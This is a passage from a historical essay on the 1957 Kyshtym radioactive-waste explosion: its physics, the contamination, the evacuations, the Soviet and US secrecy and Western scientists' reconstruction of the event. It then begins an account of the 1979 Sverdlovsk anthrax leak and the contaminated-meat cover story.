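Other accounts date the failure to September 1957, and the Norwegian Radiation Protection Authority's *The Kyshtym accident, 29th September 1957* (2007) puts it on the day of the explosion. A failure that day is physically implausible. By standard values for decay energy, 20 million curies of this waste gave off roughly 80 kilowatts of heat, which would take about two weeks to boil away 50 tonnes of water, even if no heat escaped into the ground. A failure in early September would have left enough time, but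 the 1956 account also explains why nobody intervened.

The ministry's investigators blamed the head of the reprocessing plant and its chief engineer, who they said had grossly violated the rules for storing radioactive solutions. But the two men did not create all the conditions that led to the accident. Understanding Society points instead to the haste of the bomb program, secrecy, indifference to people's health and poor maintenance. Haste and poor maintenance fit the sequence of failures well, because the plant was trying to save plutonium, lacked the capacity to clean its cooling water, and kept using tanks that nobody could repair or monitor.

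The case against secrecy is weaker for the tank explosion than for the dumping in the Techa, because the essay doesn't identify any point where secrecy kept someone from preventing the explosion. An outside engineer might have caught the error in the stability calculation, but there is no way to know.

### The explosion

The separation process had left sodium nitrate and sodium acetate in the waste, up to 100 grams of nitrate and 80 grams of acetate in every litre. As the water boiled off, the tank was left with a dry mixture of the two, which reached 330 to 350°C. Acetate is a fuel, and hot nitrate gives off the oxygen to burn it. Kabakchi and colleagues propose a reaction that, leaving out leftover moisture, amounts to

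$$\mathrm{CH_3COONa + 4\,NaNO_3 \rightarrow 2\,CO_2 + \tfrac{3}{2}\,H_2O + \tfrac{1}{2}\,Na_2O + 4\,NaNO_2}$$

The carbon dioxide and steam expand violently when they form in a closed tank.

Researchers heated samples of about 100 milligrams in the laboratory and found that a mixture of 30 percent acetate and 70 percent nitrate began to react strongly at 385°C, at least 35 degrees hotter than the reported temperature in the tank. They attribute the explosion to a spark from a faulty instrument. This is plausible, but tonnes of salt lose heat much more slowly than a tiny sample and can ignite at a lower temperature, so the salts may have exploded without a spark.

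Estimates of the explosion's force differ about fortyfold. Cochran and colleagues give the equivalent of 70 to 100 tonnes of TNT. Kabakchi and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of 5 to 10 tonnes and calculate an even lower one themselves. They assume that the tank held 30 tonnes of dry salt. The 30:70 mixture releases about 620 kilojoules per kilogram, compared with 4,520 for TNT, so the explosion was equivalent to

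$$30 \times \frac{620}{4{,}520} \approx 4.1 \text{ tonnes of TNT}$$

A mixture with more nitrate gives 2.4 tonnes.

The lower figures are more convincing. Even 80 tonnes of this mixture, as much as the entire mass of waste thrown out of the tank, would have been equivalent to only 11 tonnes of TNT. The height of the cloud also fits a smaller explosion. For a partly buried charge equivalent to $W$ tonnes of TNT, the maximum height in kilometres is about

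$$0.85 \times W^{0.2}$$

This gives 1.1 kilometres for 4.1 tonnes and 2 kilometres for 70 tonnes. The actual cloud rose about 1 kilometre.

The tank exploded at 4:20 p.m. on Sunday 29 September 1957. The blast threw the tank's 160-tonne, metre-thick concrete lid about 25 metres. It also threw out 70 to 80 tonnes of waste containing about 20 million curies. About 90 percent of the radioactivity fell within five kilometres, mostly as coarse particles. The other 2 million curies drifted north-northeast on a wind of 5 to 10 metres a second. In 10 or 11 hours they settled in a strip about 300 kilometres long, which scientists call the East Urals Radioactive Trace.

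The size of the contaminated area depends on how much strontium-90 counts as contamination.

| Strontium-90 on the ground (curies per square kilometre) | Area (square kilometres) |
|---|---|
| Over 0.1, about twice the level from worldwide bomb tests | 15,000 to 23,000 |
| Over 2, the limit the authorities set for living there | About 1,000 |
| Over 200 | About 100 |

About 270,000 people, in 217 settlements, lived in the largest of these areas. The Soviet account, which the International Atomic Energy Agency published as *Report On a Radiological Accident in the Southern Urals*, gave a much smaller area. According to ATOMICA, a Japanese nuclear encyclopedia, it described a strip 8 to 9 kilometres wide and 105 kilometres long. That is about 900 square kilometres, so the account probably covered only the land above the limit of 2 curies.

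### Why the land stayed closed

The waste was about a year old when it exploded. Iodine-131, the isotope that caused most of the harm at Hanford, had decayed away by then, since a year is 45 of its half-lives. Caesium-137 made up well under 1 percent of the activity because Mayak had already removed most of it from the waste.

About 66 percent of the activity came from cerium-144 and its short-lived decay product, praseodymium-144. Cerium-144 has a half-life of 285 days. Another 25 percent came from zirconium-95 and niobium-95, which decay even faster. Strontium-90 and its decay product, yttrium-90, made up only 5.4 percent, but strontium-90 has a half-life of 28.8 years. In each pair, the decay product disappears at the same rate as its parent, so the half-life formula applies to both together. Of the 2 million curies that left the site, cerium and its product accounted for about 1.3 million,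 and strontium and its product for about 108,000. Ten years later, the amounts left were

$$1{,}316{,}000 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{3{,}652/285} \approx 180 \text{ curies}$$

for cerium and

$$108{,}000 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10/28.8} \approx 85{,}000 \text{ curies}$$

for strontium. Cerium had started with 12 times as much activity as strontium and ended the decade with less than 1/400 as much.

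| Time since the explosion | Cerium-144 and product (curies) | Strontium-90 and product (curies) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,316,000 | 108,000 |
| 1 year | 541,000 | 105,000 |
| 2 years | 223,000 | 103,000 |
| 4 years | 38,000 | 98,000 |
| 10 years | 180 | 85,000 |
| 30 years | Almost none | 52,000 |

By this calculation, cerium was still twice as active as strontium after two years, and strontium overtook it after nearly three. The Norwegian Radiation Protection Authority, however, writes that cerium was no longer a significant part of the contamination within two years. *Multiannual Assessment of Quality of Plantago major L. Seed Progeny*, a study of plants in the area, allows four years for the short-lived isotopes to decay, which fits the figures better.

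The same formula gives a rough idea of how long land would stay closed if the authorities did nothing but wait. If land starts with $D$ curies of strontium-90 per square kilometre, the time it takes to fall to the limit of 2 curies is

$$28.8 \times \log_2\left(\frac{D}{2}\right) \text{ years}$$

Land with 4 curies per square kilometre would take 29 years, and land with 100 curies would take about 160 years. The most contaminated ground near Mayak, with roughly 4,000 curies, would take more than 300 years.

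In practice, the authorities reopened much of the land sooner, and began reclaiming it in 1961. Farmers ploughed the contaminated surface soil more than 50 centimetres down, below the roots of many crops, and grew crops that absorb little strontium. They also gave livestock extra calcium, which reduces how much strontium the animals absorb. Of the 59,000 hectares that Chelyabinsk region had taken out of farming, 40,000 were back in use by about 1978, according to ATOMICA. About 180 square kilometres near the site of the explosion were still off limits in 2007.

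### Who moved, and when

Mayak had no plan for a nuclear emergency. According to the historian Kate Brown, in *The Kyshtym Explosion*, its managers were out of town when the tank exploded and were eventually found at the Moscow circus. The authorities sent soldiers to clean up the site but left prisoners in their barracks nearby. Several dozen people went to hospital with radiation poisoning.

Mayak's specialists were quicker to measure the fallout, and during the first night they took readings along the plume's path as far as 105 kilometres away. On 2 October the authorities approved an emergency program of evacuations, food inspections and mapping, then moved people out in three stages.

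| Time after the explosion | Date | Villages | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 14 days | October 1957 | 3 | 1,100 |
| 250 days | Early June 1958 | 7 | 2,280 |
| 330 to 670 days | Late August 1958 to the end of July 1959 | 12 | 8,300 |

The total is nearly 11,700 evacuees, but the Norwegian Radiation Protection Authority gives 10,700 and Standring and colleagues give 10,200. Akleyev lists a fourth village, Kirpichiki, in the first evacuation. The sources agree that most evacuees stayed in their villages for many months before leaving.

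Gamma rays from the ground made the first evacuation urgent. *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth* estimates external doses of 65 to 130 rad in the villages evacuated within ten days and 5 to 27 rad in those evacuated within 250 days. Standring and colleagues give a lower figure for the three nearest villages, an average of 57 rem to the bone marrow. By either estimate, people there received more radiation in about two weeks than Mayak's average worker did in a year at the plant's worst period.

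Those who stayed longer also ate contaminated food. The explosion came during the harvest, when much of the grain lay in the open or under poor cover, and bread made from it became the main source of contamination in people's diet. Inspectors began checking food that autumn, but they had no official limits until 7 May 1958. Mayak's laboratory, still the only one in the area, could not keep up with the measurements.

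Brown writes that soldiers in protective suits arrived the day after the explosion and told farmers to bury their crops. Men, women and children did this with their bare hands, often barefoot. Monitors then found contamination on fields, houses, animals and people. In the worst villages they recorded 400 microroentgens a second, or 1.4 roentgens an hour. Ten days outdoors at that rate would add up to nearly 350 roentgens. The estimated doses are much lower, partly because people spent some of the time indoors.

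Brown and Akleyev disagree about whether money limited the evacuations. Brown writes that officials planned to move more villages but found rebuilding them expensive, so they bought up and destroyed contaminated produce instead. According to Akleyev, the authorities did not consider the cost and based their decisions on contamination and doses. Brown counts four villages resettled between the first evacuation and the end of 1958, but Akleyev lists seven by June 1958, so her account of this period may be incomplete. But Akleyev does not explain why people living above the official limit waited up to 22 months to be moved. Mapping explains only some of the delay, because the authorities had their first map of the contaminated area by 25 January 1958.

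The closed city got better protection, with guards turning away contaminated vehicles and keeping out the soldiers and temporary clean-up workers. But about 3,000 employees still quit in the following months, and managers spent 11 million roubles on reassuring the rest. The employees could leave because they had heard rumours and seen the fallout. Some later asked to come back after finding empty shops and bad services outside.

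The response in 1957 was still much faster than on the Techa, where there had been no emergency measures. Doctors examined people from the nearest villages within days of the explosion, whereas the first examinations on the Techa were in 1951. Akleyev attributes the slow response on the river partly to a lack of scientific criteria for protecting the public. Some people went through both disasters. About 1,500 of the 21,427 people in the main health study of the 1957 explosion had previously moved away from the Techa.

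Early in 1958 the authorities closed 700 square kilometres to housing and farming, and police guarded the area. Villagers nearby kept using some of the land for grazing and hay, because they had too little clean pasture and no official information about the contamination.

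## How the Kyshtym disaster was hidden and uncovered, 1957 to 1989

The explosion had lit up the sky, which police could not hide by keeping people off the contaminated land. A week later, on 6 October 1957, a local newspaper explained the glow as the northern lights, according to Rabl (2012) in *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957*, an article on the Environment & Society Portal. An informant later told the CIA that newspapers in Chelyabinsk had made a "flimsy attempt" at this story while the city's hospitals filled with casualties, many suffering from the effects of radiation. His account is one of several CIA reports in *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request*, a file that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator of civilian reactors, compiled in 1978.

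The authorities' precautions also made people suspicious. Another informant said that in the city of Kamensk-Uralsky, every shop selling milk, meat or other food closed after an accident at a nuclear plant. Trains and trucks brought fresh supplies two days later, and people queued at the vehicles as they had in the worst shortages of the war. Some leading citizens angered everyone else by wearing small radiation counters that ordinary people could not get.

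Evacuees received no official explanation. According to a CIA report of February 1961, some people from the contaminated villages could take only the clothes they were wearing. Their old villages burned, and the government built them new ones. The report's informant also said that health inspectors checked the food that peasants brought to the Chelyabinsk market, and that some people avoided swimming in the local lakes and rivers. Residents therefore knew the area was dangerous but had to rely on rumour to judge how dangerous it was.

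### What informants told the CIA

The CIA heard about the accident within eight months. In May 1958 it recorded that Soviet employees and visitors at the Brussels world's fair had independently given similar accounts of an accidental atomic explosion in the Chelyabinsk region that spring. They said people throughout the Soviet Union knew about it. According to some rumours, many people had died, but the generally accepted figure was "several score".

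The table lists the main informants' accounts that the CIA later released.

| CIA report | When the informant thought it happened | What the informant described |
|---|---|---|
| May 1958 | Spring 1958 | An accidental atomic explosion |
| March 1959 | Winter 1957 | An accident at a nuclear plant at Kasli, near Kyshtym, and closed food shops |
| August 1959 | Before June 1959 | Contaminated soil and the resettlement of several places |
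| February 1961 | March 1958 | An explosion that wrecked part of the Kyshtym plant |
| December 1961 (two reports) | Spring 1960 or 1961 | An explosion, red dust on the trees and a hospital full of burned patients |
| September 1976 | About 1956 | An explosion that lit up the sky |
| January 1977 | 1957 to 1959 | A film of a 20-megaton bomb test on a mock town |
| March 1977 | 1958 | A blast at a store of nuclear waste |

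The informants agreed on the region but not on the year or the cause, and none gave the correct date. Several described contaminated land or empty villages. The February 1961 informant blamed the plant's waste for contaminating large areas, but did not know whether the explosion had been nuclear or chemical. None of the released reports from before November 1976 connected the explosion itself with stored waste.

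Some of the reports may describe other events, or events that never happened. In the NRC's *Another Perspective of the 1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (1979), scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory doubted that the two reports of December 1961 described the Kyshtym accident. The dates conflicted, and the informants placed the fallout about 130 kilometres south of Kasli, although the real plume had drifted north-northeast.

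The CIA's released papers show only that it knew of a serious accident somewhere near Kyshtym. They do not support Rabl's claim that by 1960 informants and aerial spy photographs had given the agency a clear picture of what had happened. An undated CIA summary of the plant placed its reactor in a tunnel under a river. The only released paper on aerial images dates from December 1976, when analysts looked for a nuclear waste burial ground near the town of Blagoveshchensk and found none. They were looking in the wrong place, more than 300 kilometres west of Kasli, because a Soviet exile had just named Blagoveshchensk in a British magazine. The CIA may have known more, since it withheld other documents in full.

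### Medvedev's article

The exile was Zhores Medvedev, a geneticist who had lived in London since 1973. Patterson (1979), in *Nuclear Disaster in the Urals*, a review of the book Medvedev later wrote about the accident, reports that the Soviet authorities confined him in a psychiatric hospital for writing a history of Trofim Lysenko, the agronomist whose pseudoscience displaced genetics under Stalin. They later withdrew his citizenship.

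*Two decades of dissidence* (Medvedev, 1976), published in *New Scientist* on 4 November, was about how Soviet scientists had come to oppose their government. Medvedev mentioned the accident only to explain why the country's nuclear physicists turned against Lysenko. After the accident, he wrote, no Soviet laboratory could routinely test the victims for damaged chromosomes, and doctors did not know how to measure patients' radiation doses. The shocked physicists then pressed Nikita Khrushchev's government until it allowed genetics again, at least in medicine and radiation research.

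He described the accident itself in one long paragraph. He wrote that the nuclear industry had buried reactor waste near Blagoveshchensk for years, and that in 1958 the waste overheated and erupted "like a violent volcano". Strong winds carried the radioactive clouds hundreds of miles. Officials ordered many places to evacuate only after people had symptoms of radiation sickness. By his account, tens of thousands of people were affected and hundreds died.

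Medvedev was right that stored waste had overheated and exploded, that wind had spread it and that many people had left too late. He named the wrong town and dated the explosion to 1958, when it had happened only about three months before that year began. He also described a nuclear explosion in shallow burial pits, but the waste was in tanks and exploded through a chemical reaction.

A few days after the article appeared, a reporter asked Sir John Hill, chairman of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, about it. Hill called the story "pure science fiction" and "a figment of the imagination", and newspapers in Britain and abroad quoted him widely. Medvedev was astonished, because he had assumed that Western experts already knew about the accident.

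In December 1976 Lev Tumerman, a former Soviet professor living in Israel, supported Zhores Medvedev's account in a letter to the *Jerusalem Post*. Stanley Auerbach, who ran Oak Ridge's environmental research, later interviewed Tumerman and described the conversation to the NRC. In 1961 Tumerman had gone to a nature reserve in the Chelyabinsk region for a secret meeting of biologists opposed to Lysenko. On the road near Sverdlovsk he saw warning signs, and when he wanted a drink of water, he learned the area was polluted.

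The NRC file contains a similar story, which the CIA recorded in March 1977. The CIA's informant had driven north towards Sverdlovsk in June 1961, through land where only the chimneys of destroyed houses still stood. Signs told drivers not to stop for the next 20 to 30 kilometres. Like Tumerman, he wanted to stop for water, but his driver refused. The two accounts are so alike that they may both come from Tumerman. If so, the CIA report does not independently confirm his letter. Tumerman himself saw only the empty land, four years after the explosion, and learned about its cause from other people.

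### Why Washington kept quiet

In September 1977 Richard Pollock of Critical Mass, an American energy campaign group, asked the CIA for its files on the accident under the Freedom of Information Act. In November the agency sent him three press items in full and 11 of its own papers with passages deleted, and withheld another 15 documents entirely. According to NZPA's *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster*, the group accused the agency of keeping the accident secret for nearly 20 years.

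Rabl writes on the Environment & Society Portal that the US government kept the papers from the public to protect the image of the young nuclear industry and to avoid questions about Hanford. Many people find this explanation persuasive because a deadly Soviet accident would have made excellent Cold War propaganda, yet the government did not use it.

The secrecy is well documented, but no released paper from before 1976 gives a reason for it. In its letter to Pollock, the CIA justified the deletions by citing classification rules, the need to protect intelligence sources and methods, and personal privacy. The same concerns could explain the earlier silence. Most of the reports came from individuals, and Soviet officials might have been able to identify some of them from the details. Vague and contradictory rumours were also weak evidence for a public accusation.

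CIA's *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978), a secret memo from October of that year, contains better evidence of a political motive. A panel of advisers on nuclear intelligence had suggested that the agency publish an unclassified account. The memo recommended against it, on the grounds that Americans were arguing intensely about the safety of nuclear power and the storage of radioactive waste, and the CIA could "get caught in the middle". It also noted that nobody was pressing the agency to release anything.

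The debate about nuclear power did influence the CIA in 1978. But the panel had wanted to publish to calm the public, because it thought the press stories were exaggerated. If the CIA had mainly wanted to protect the industry, it would have had good reason to accept the panel's suggestion. The memo's author seems to have been more worried about the agency's own position, and the released parts of the memo do not mention Hanford.

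The memo is also good evidence that some American officials sincerely disbelieved Medvedev. Its author called a massive explosion in a nuclear waste store "a scientifically incredible event". He was writing a secret document for the head of the CIA, so he had little reason to pretend.

Officials at the Department of Energy held the same view and had more at stake, because their department owned Hanford's waste tanks. Congressman Morris Udall had asked the department whether mismanaged waste had caused the Soviet accident and how American practices of the late 1950s compared. Under Secretary Dale Myers replied in January 1978. He assumed the two countries had stored their waste in broadly similar ways, and wrote that his department's safety analysts had been "unable to conceive of a credible accident" involving exploding waste.

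Myers also wrongly told Udall that the CIA reports gave "no basis whatsoever" for blaming mismanaged waste. Two months earlier, the CIA had released its report of March 1977, in which the informant blamed the blast on negligent storage of plutonium waste. The claim was only hearsay, but Myers could have said so instead of denying that the reports contained it. His letter is the clearest sign in the released papers of an official playing down a danger that also concerned American plants. But he wrote it after the story had become public, so it cannot explain why the CIA kept quiet in 1958.

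Soviet officials were still denying the accident in 1978. That year, according to the NRC file, an American team visiting the Soviet Union to discuss nuclear safety showed its hosts a *New York Times* article about it. The hosts said they knew nothing about the accident and that their agencies dealt only with peaceful power plants. Some of them may have been telling the truth, because of compartmentalization.

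### How Medvedev worked from ecology papers

Hill's dismissal of his account led Medvedev to look for proof. He could not visit the Urals or see secret files, so he searched Soviet scientific journals and published what he found as a book in 1979.

Medvedev knew whose work to look for. In 1958, as Patterson recounts, an old professor had invited him to join a secret research station that would study the effects of radioactivity in the region. Medvedev refused because it meant accepting complete censorship and a ban on publishing, but he knew the names of some colleagues who went. Their names disappeared from the journals until the late 1960s, when the censors relaxed and the scientists began to publish studies of plants, fish and animals living with high levels of radioactivity. They did not name the sites, and they described the contamination as experimental.

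Medvedev looked for details that could not belong to an experiment. The papers reported between 0.2 and 3.4 millicuries of strontium-90 per square metre of land. Since a square kilometre contains a million square metres, the upper figure is equivalent to

$$3.4 \times 10^{-3} \times 10^{6} = 3{,}400 \text{ curies per square kilometre}$$

That is 1,700 times the limit the Soviet authorities had set for living there, and close to the level on the most contaminated ground near Mayak. Auerbach told the NRC that nobody would deliberately spread so much radioactive material over such a large area. For comparison, he mentioned an experimental plot that was 100 metres square.

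The animals gave Medvedev a way to estimate the size of the area. Suppose that researchers collect $n$ animals, which make up a fraction $f$ of the local population, and that $d$ animals live on each square kilometre. The area is then

$$A = \frac{n}{f \times d}$$

The papers described at least 21 contaminated deer. Medvedev assumed that the researchers had killed only a small part of the herd, and calculated that the contaminated land must cover at least 260 square kilometres. The Oak Ridge scientists thought his assumptions reasonable, but noted that the area could be about ten times smaller if the researchers had killed every deer. They still concluded that the contaminated land and lakes covered well over 25 square kilometres, far more than any known experimental site. Two of the lakes covered 4.5 and 11.3 square kilometres.

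Other papers showed how the contamination had arrived. In one "experiment", radiation had killed whole stands of mature trees, and the damage was worse on the windward side of the forest. Wind must have carried the material there, because a scientist spreading strontium evenly by hand or a river flooding the land would not have produced this pattern.

Medvedev worked out the location from the wildlife and landscape described in the papers. The Oak Ridge scientists checked his answer by comparing the plants, animals, soils and lakes in the papers with Soviet reference works. Only one area, in the Chelyabinsk region, had the right combination. Auerbach said that one of the papers also named the region.

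When a paper gave both the year of its samples and the time since the contamination, readers could work out the date of the accident by subtraction. Oak Ridge estimated that most of the studies on land took place 9 to 12 years after the contamination. This method could not distinguish September 1957 from early 1958, which may be why Medvedev and the Oak Ridge scientists both kept dating the accident to the winter.

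Medvedev greatly overestimated the total amount of strontium. He inferred from the concentration in one lake that about a billion curies had fallen on the surrounding land and drained into the water. According to Auerbach, this was more strontium-90 than Hanford had in its waste tanks after decades of production. It is also nearly 2,000 times as much as the Mayak tank threw out. The lake had an outlet, and strontium moves through soil too slowly for most of it to reach the water within ten years. Auerbach's team estimated that the lake held between 100,000 and a million curies.

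Western scientists could have noticed these studies earlier. In 1971 Soviet researchers presented some of the work at an international conference in Geneva on peaceful uses of atomic energy. Sir John Hill chaired the session, and Patterson writes that nobody in the audience asked a question.

### The Oak Ridge and Los Alamos analyses

Medvedev visited Oak Ridge around the end of 1977 and persuaded its ecologists to take up the question. They examined at least 115 Soviet papers, and Auerbach presented the results to the NRC in May 1979. Before he began, Commissioner John Ahearne asked whether he had seen secret intelligence on the accident. Auerbach called this a difficult question and said he knew classified information existed, but that it had not changed what he was about to say.

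His team went further than Medvedev mainly by using the mixture of isotopes to work out what had exploded. Splitting atoms in a reactor or a bomb produces strontium-90 and caesium-137 with roughly equal radioactivity, and the two decay at similar rates. On the contaminated land, however, strontium was more than 100 times as active as caesium, so the contamination could not have come from a damaged reactor or a bomb. Someone must have removed the caesium from the waste first, or heat must have driven it off during processing. Auerbach suggested that Soviet engineers might have extracted it to make radiation sources for sterilising food. Later records confirmed that Mayak had taken most of the caesium out of the waste.

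The Oak Ridge scientists also estimated how old the waste had been. One study of a lake began when cerium-144 was about ten times as active as strontium-90. Cerium decays much faster, so this ratio halves roughly every 293 days. From it, they concluded that the waste had been only one to two years old when it escaped. The figures that became available later agree well with this: in the Mayak waste, which was about a year old, the ratio was 12 to 1. If the waste had been five years older, it would have been

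$$12 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{5 \times 365/293} \approx 0.16$$

or about one part cerium to six parts strontium. Medvedev's idea that the explosion had come from waste buried over many years was therefore wrong, although he was right to blame waste.

Auerbach listed several ways in which the waste could have exploded. Too much plutonium might have collected in one place and started a nuclear chain reaction, or radiation might have split water into hydrogen and oxygen. Nitrates might also have reacted with leftover solvents or exploded on their own, as a cargo of ammonium nitrate had done at Texas City in 1947. The solvent theory was close to what had happened, which was a reaction between nitrate and acetate. His team could not rule out that Mayak had also discharged waste into the water for years, which it had in fact done, but they judged a release from a store of high-level waste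 to be the most credible explanation. Trabalka, Eyman and Auerbach published a fuller analysis in *Science* in 1980, which again supported the view that there had been an accident.

Medvedev also visited Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the first atomic bombs, where scientists were more sceptical. The laboratory's director, Harold Agnew, and the physicist Edward Teller dismissed his findings and challenged him to produce concrete evidence. Patterson thought this unreasonable because Teller knew that Medvedev, as an exile, could not go and collect any.

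In *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster*, Soran and Stillman (1982) of Los Alamos accepted that there was a contaminated area east of Kyshtym but rejected a waste accident. They mainly blamed Soviet carelessness and disregard for people and the environment. In a passage quoted by Understanding Society, they considered it more likely that there had been "a series of relatively minor incidents, embellished by rumor" and made much worse by sloppy practices.

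They were right that Mayak was careless, since it put more radioactivity into the Techa River than the 1957 explosion sent beyond the site. They also had reason to suspect exaggeration, because the CIA's informants had mixed up dates and events. But years of dumping waste in a river could not explain why trees had died on the windward side of a forest, and a series of small leaks does not readily explain why waste across so much land and water had the same unusual lack of caesium.

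Another explanation was that acid rain and the local soil had damaged the landscape. *Russian Kyshtym incident*, a 1982 article from Vanderbilt University in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, rejected this explanation. In a note, the journal's editor listed five competing explanations for the contamination, including careless waste management, fallout from bomb tests and an explosion in a reprocessing plant. Six years after Medvedev's article, Western specialists still had not agreed on what had happened.

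### The Soviet admission of 1989

On 16 June 1989 the Soviet Union admitted for the first time that a tank of radioactive waste had exploded at one of its nuclear weapons plants. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*, officials said the fallout had covered about 400 square miles (1,000 square kilometres) and that 10,000 people had left their homes.

The admission settled the dispute about the cause. Medvedev had been right about exploding waste, and the Oak Ridge scientists had correctly identified the type of waste and its approximate age. Los Alamos, the CIA and Hill had been wrong to reject the explosion. The admission did not confirm Medvedev's claim that hundreds of people had died. The several dozen hospital cases that Brown reports do not settle the question either, because they leave out any later cancers.

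The admission also left out most of the contaminated land. The 400 square miles it reported roughly match the area where contamination exceeded the official limit for living there.

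## The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, 1979

When Soviet officials admitted the Mayak explosion in June 1989, they were still blaming infected meat for the 1979 epidemic in Sverdlovsk, also in the Urals. The city had 1.2 million people and a large arms industry. Compound 19, a closed military microbiology institute, stood in its southern district, Chkalovsky. People living nearby did not know that the institute had a weapons program involving anthrax.

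People lived and worked all around the institute. About 5,000 people lived inside Compound 19, and another 10,000 lived next door in Compound 32, an army base, according to *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994). A crowded neighbourhood of small private houses lay south of the base, and beyond it was a ceramics factory with about 1,500 daytime workers. Many civilians worked on the bases, and soldiers' relatives worked in the city.

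On Monday 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19. The investigators later worked out the date from weather records and the victims' movements. A steady wind from the north-northwest carried the spores over the base, the houses and the factory, and on to villages up to 50 kilometres away.

### The first patients

People began to fall ill on 4 April. The prologue to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes the next few days. Yakov Klipnitzer, chief doctor at Hospital 20, telephoned Margarita Ilyenko, who ran the smaller Hospital 24, to ask whether any of her patients were dying. Two people from her hospital had just died in his, apparently of severe pneumonia. He rang again the next day to report more deaths. Ilyenko found this hard to believe, because people very rarely died of pneumonia.

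Patients with fevers, coughs, vomiting and chest pains soon filled the wards. Some felt better after first aid and set off home, then collapsed in the street. Roza Gaziyeva, the head of admissions at Hospital 20, remembered four patients dying on the night of 5 April.

Meselson and colleagues list 66 people who died, and the earliest dated death is on 8 April. Only four deaths on the list have no date, too few to account for all the deaths the doctors described. Either the doctors remembered these deaths as a few days earlier than they were, or the list is missing some of the first victims.

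Other doctors diagnosed the first two cases as intestinal blockages and operated, but found no blockage, according to Meselson (1986), *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak*. The memo records conversations between Meselson, a Harvard biologist who later led the investigation in the city, and four Soviet physicians who had dealt with the epidemic.

Hospital staff feared the disease was contagious. Some refused to come to work, and others refused to go home in case they infected their families. The health authorities set up an infectious disease ward at Hospital 40 for all the patients. Disinfection workers in protective suits then spread chlorine through Hospital 20, which frightened people even more.

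Vets identified anthrax before the doctors did. Sheep began dying on 5 April in Abramovo, a village 50 kilometres downwind, and laboratory tests soon confirmed the cause. But the hospital doctors had apparently not heard about the animals, according to *The Political Determinants of Delayed Diagnosis* (2002) by Jeanne Guillemin, the sociologist who ran the investigation's interviews with victims' families. Civilian vets had made the diagnosis themselves and could have told the hospitals, so military secrecy does not explain this delay.

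### Abramova's autopsy

On 10 April Hospital 40 called in Faina Abramova, a retired pathologist, to examine a 37-year-old man who had died over the weekend. He had been at Compound 32 for army reserve training. Abramova found infection in his lungs and lymph nodes and a red ring of bleeding around his brain. This ring, which pathologists call a "cardinal's cap", is a distinctive sign of anthrax.

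That evening, while dancing at a reception, she whispered the diagnosis to a younger colleague, Lev Grinberg. He was stunned, and asked where in Sverdlovsk anthrax could have come from. The next day he saw similar damage in the bodies of three women. By the time laboratory tests confirmed anthrax on 11 April, nine days after the release, at least 21 people had died.

The Soviet physicians gave Meselson a different sequence, in which Vladimir Nikiforov, an infectious disease specialist from Moscow, arrived on 6 April and provisionally diagnosed anthrax the next day. Hoffman and Guillemin both put his arrival on 11 or 12 April, and Guillemin writes that city officials called Moscow for help on 9 April. The later date is more convincing. One of the first things Nikiforov did was tell the hospital staff that anthrax does not spread from person to person, and he is unlikely to have left them in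 fear for five days.

Doctors in Sverdlovsk might have struggled even with better information. After someone mailed anthrax spores to American offices in 2001, doctors at first misdiagnosed 10 of the 11 people who developed inhalation anthrax. Six of the 11 worked at postal facilities that, according to news reports, had handled the contaminated letters. Those workplaces gave doctors a clue, while the doctors in Sverdlovsk did not know there was anything to look for.

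### The meat story

At 2 p.m. on 12 April, Nikiforov gathered the doctors and asked for their findings. Abramova spoke last and said it was anthrax, and Nikiforov agreed. Pyotr Burgasov, the Soviet deputy health minister, then announced that the source was contaminated meat from a village about 15 kilometres away, and nobody objected. Burgasov had worked at Compound 19 in the 1950s, so he had more reason than most to consider the laboratory there as a possible source.

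By 1986 the story had become much more detailed. Burgasov and his colleagues told Meselson that a wet summer in 1978 had left farmers short of fodder, so the authorities sold them a feed made from slaughterhouse waste and grain. A plant at Aramil, just outside the city, had sterilised one 29-ton batch badly. Animals ate it and caught anthrax, and their owners sold the meat privately. They reported 96 cases, 17 of them skin infections, and 64 deaths, all from gastrointestinal anthrax.

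The story was believable because anthrax was common in the region's livestock. The physicians counted 156 outbreaks among animals there between 1949 and 1978, and sheep were dying that April. But the physicians' own figures should have raised doubts, since families would normally have shared the meat and no two patients came from the same household.

Nobody has established who invented the explanation. In Statecraft's interview *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, Meselson said he was sure it came from the people at Compound 19, because their commander would not have wanted to tell Moscow that he had killed dozens of citizens. Meselson inferred this from the commander's motives and had no document or witness to support it. Health officials may instead have assumed a familiar explanation, and the military may have let them believe it.

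Some Soviet leaders learned the truth, though it is unclear when. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) includes a 1992 interview with Boris Yeltsin, who ran the region for the Communist Party in 1979. Yeltsin said the official conclusion had blamed a dog, but the KGB later admitted that the military was responsible. He said he went to see the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, who telephoned the defence minister and ordered the weapons facilities scrapped. Meselson remembered a different version from Yeltsin's memoirs, in which Yeltsin asked Andropov about the cause and never heard back.

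The military told the civilian authorities nothing about a leak. Hospital officials were told only to prepare for some kind of infectious disease, according to a Los Angeles Times report reprinted in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. If that warning came before the first patients arrived, whoever gave it already expected people to fall ill. Klipnitzer and Ilyenko do not seem to have received it, since the first deaths surprised them.

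### The public health campaign

Civilian officials ran the response, with little or no help from the army. From 12 April, ambulances took most suspected cases to Hospital 40, which had separate areas for screening, intensive care and autopsies. Doctors gave patients penicillin and other antibiotics, anti-anthrax serum and artificial respiration. This treatment suited both inhalation and intestinal anthrax, so the meat story probably did little harm to patients who reached the ward in time.

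Guillemin reports that 4,000 volunteers went door to door in the affected district, looking for new cases, disinfecting sickrooms and giving antibiotics to victims' families. But living with a patient put nobody at risk, and the volunteers missed most of the people who had been downwind and needed the drugs. Some of the families did live in the path of the spores, and Guillemin thinks the antibiotics may have prevented a few late cases among them.

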